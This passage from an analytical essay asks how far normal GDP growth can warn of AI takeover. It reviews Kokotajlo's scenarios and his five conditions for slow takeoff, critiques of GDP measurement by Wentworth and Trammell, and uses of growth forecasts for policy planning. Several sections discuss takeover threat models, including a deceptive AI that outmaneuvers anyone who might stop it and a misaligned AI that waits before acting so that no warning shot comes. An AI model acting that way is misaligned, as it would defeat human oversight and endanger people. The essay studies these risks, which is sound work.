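| Half and half | 15% |
| All takeover first | 19.5% |

The second row uses Christiano's earlier estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, of about a one-third chance of fast takeoff. Fast takeoff is not quite the same as takeover before growth, but the row shows roughly how much reassurance someone with mixed views could take. Someone who is sure that takeover would come first could take almost none.

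A year of normal growth also changes what kind of danger is left. In the third row, takeover before growth rises from half of the near danger to 70 percent of it. So the longer growth stays normal, the less people who still think danger is close should rely on growth to warn them. A second normal year would usually be weaker evidence than the first, because slow adoption could explain both.

Normal growth would be much more informative if companies sold their best AI immediately and customers put it to use within months, because an AI able to take over would then probably have raised output first. If that lowered the 95 percent to 50 percent, one normal year would cut the chance of near danger in the third row to about 10 percent. Normal growth would also be more reassuring if AI had to build its own robots and power stations before it could take over, or if AI revenue were flat and AI research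 no faster than before. But in late 2026, AI revenue is rising steeply and METR has found that research is speeding up at Anthropic, so normal growth is probably at least partly due to the delay before better AI raises output.

Jones and Tonetti give another reason for caution. In their model, automation accelerates growth very slowly, because tasks that only people can do limit output even after machines do most of the others. If that is right, even worlds in which growth comes first could have many years of normal growth, and the 40 percent in the example is too low.

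### Sudden growth and sudden danger

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes two scenarios in which AI and the economy change at very different speeds.

In one scenario, AI improves gradually but growth arrives suddenly. Companies build profitable AI several years before anyone builds dangerous AI, but deploying it around the world takes years. A deceptive AI then appears and needs much less time to neutralize its opponents, so the point of no return passes while growth is still normal. By the time the older robots and self-driving cars are in wide use, far better technology exists, and growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between. People still have warning, because the earlier AI has made a lot of money and caused visible failures, and everyone is already alarmed.

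In the other scenario, AI becomes dangerous suddenly, but economic growth speeds up gradually. A government requisitions the country's main computing centers and works with a leading company to train an AI much larger than any before it. The result matches human intelligence but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, 200 times the cost of an office worker paid $50 an hour, so few businesses can use it. But it is unusually good at predicting human behavior and soon outmaneuvers anyone who might stop it. Its high cost and some remaining restrictions then slow its effect on the economy, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

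Christiano's doubling test would class the first world as a fast takeoff and the second as a slow one. That is the wrong way round for anyone who wants to know how much warning people had. Kokotajlo would instead judge the speed of takeoff by five conditions in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- **Warning shots.** AI causes smaller failures from which people can learn before it causes an irreversible one.
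- **Heterogeneity.** The most important AI systems differ from one another. If they were all versions of the same model, they might all share a flaw.
- **Risk awareness.** Far more people are far more worried about AI than before.
- **Multipolarity.** Many projects are making progress, so no single company or government is far ahead.
- **Craziness.** The world is changing fast and in strange ways, and plans made earlier may no longer fit it.

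On this definition, takeoff is slower when more of these conditions hold. Kokotajlo concedes that the definition is imprecise, but prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. The conditions bear much more directly than GDP on whether people could respond. They also bring both benefits and risks. A dozen rival projects, for example, would make it harder for one AI to overpower everyone, but also harder to agree on a pause.

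Warning shots might also never come, because a misaligned AI could wait for a better time to act. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo gave this as a reason developers can't simply keep fixing problems as they appear. A year without warning shots would then be weak evidence of safety, for much the same reason as a year of normal growth.

### When GDP misses the change

A growth threshold is useful only if GDP rises when the economy is transformed. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth gives an example in which measured growth depends heavily on the prices used. An economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, each worth $1 a unit. A better way to make brass then cuts its price to 10 cents and raises production to 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices but grows only 36 percent, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new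 ones. The Fisher index used in the US accounts would show growth of 102 percent.

The choice of goods matters too. A household might spend $50 on things AI can make and $50 on things it can't. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do therefore changes the cost of living by about a tenth.

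In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has improved least, so its curve could stay smooth through a huge jump in AI. Several commenters thought this went too far. Since 1996, US statisticians have used chained indexes, which update the prices every year. One commenter showed that such an index is a reasonable guide to gains over short periods, though not over many decades. A good that remains valuable to people as it gets cheaper keeps its weight in the index because they keep spending money on it. This is a fairly good defense of growth as a warning sign, since a government would be comparing this year with last year.

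But a chained index still works best when people adopt a technology gradually. Another commenter imagines a pill that gives people 30 more years of health. The pill raises GDP a great deal if it is expensive at first and gets cheaper over time. If it is very cheap from the first day, it adds little, and GDP might fall as the rest of the healthcare industry collapses. The commenter concludes that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption".

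Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, identifies a problem that updating the prices can't fix. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. In Trammell's example, the supply of food grows 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows only 1 percent a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls toward 1 percent, even though nobody has less food and everybody now has music as well. If a government then banned quartets, GDP would fall to a lower level than if nobody had ever invented them, even though the amount of food would be exactly the same.

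The same could happen after full automation. Imagine that robots double the output of every existing product each year, but that people spend 95 percent of their money on newer things whose supply grows 1 percent a year. GDP growth is then

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 percent

A government waiting for 30 percent growth would see nothing of the kind while its factories doubled their output every year.

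Trammell thinks GDP growth could become almost unimaginably fast, since some octopuses can multiply about 250,000-fold in a generation of roughly a year, and robots that build robots might eventually do better. But Trammell also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will permanently hold growth to no more than about ten times its current rate. The median forecast for peak growth is also about ten times the current rate, or roughly 30 percent a year. So even someone who expects AI to automate nearly everything could think there is about an even chance that growth never goes much beyond the usual threshold for calling it explosive.

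Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident that official figures would show explosive growth. They note that early GDP estimates have had no consistent bias, and that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Statistical agencies would also have larger budgets in a richer world. These are good answers to the worry that agencies would measure the economy badly, but they don't address Trammell's argument that the average would come out low even if agencies measured every good perfectly.

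Trammell would track energy consumption to measure how fast an economy is using up physical resources. That would be a better guide than GDP to the size of an automated industrial base, though it would not show who controlled the machines.

### Planning for growth itself

Growth milestones are most useful for decisions that depend on output, regardless of takeover risk. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, model the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent a year. A labor ministry would prepare very differently for these two cases, and growth figures could help it tell which one the economy was closer to.

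Small differences in growth also matter over long periods. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 if it grew 3.5 percent a year, the economists' median forecast for very rapid AI progress, and $43.7 trillion if it grew 2.5 percent a year. The extra 25 percent would make a large difference to a pension system.

It is also reasonable to prepare for much faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the institute now thinks explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios than before. The paper's model should not be taken too literally, since it also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion Stargate project.

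Milestones are useful for setting taxes and benefits because legislatures are slow. An economy growing 85 percent a year would more than triple in the two years a legislature might spend on a bill. Plan A's dividend is $45,000 a person in 2032. Paying that to 340 million Americans would cost about $15 trillion a year, or half of today's US economy, so no government could sensibly promise it now. But a government could pass a law now that starts payments once output reaches a stated level and raises them as output grows.

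Growth forecasts can also help identify what an economy might run out of. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. If people used land no more efficiently than now, output could grow about 67-fold before construction covered all the habitable land. That would take 16 years at 30 percent growth and just under seven at 85 percent. Plan A's 200-fold growth would therefore require people to use land about three times as efficiently. Electricity would probably run short much sooner, so a government that saw growth pass 10 percent would have good reason to start approving power lines.
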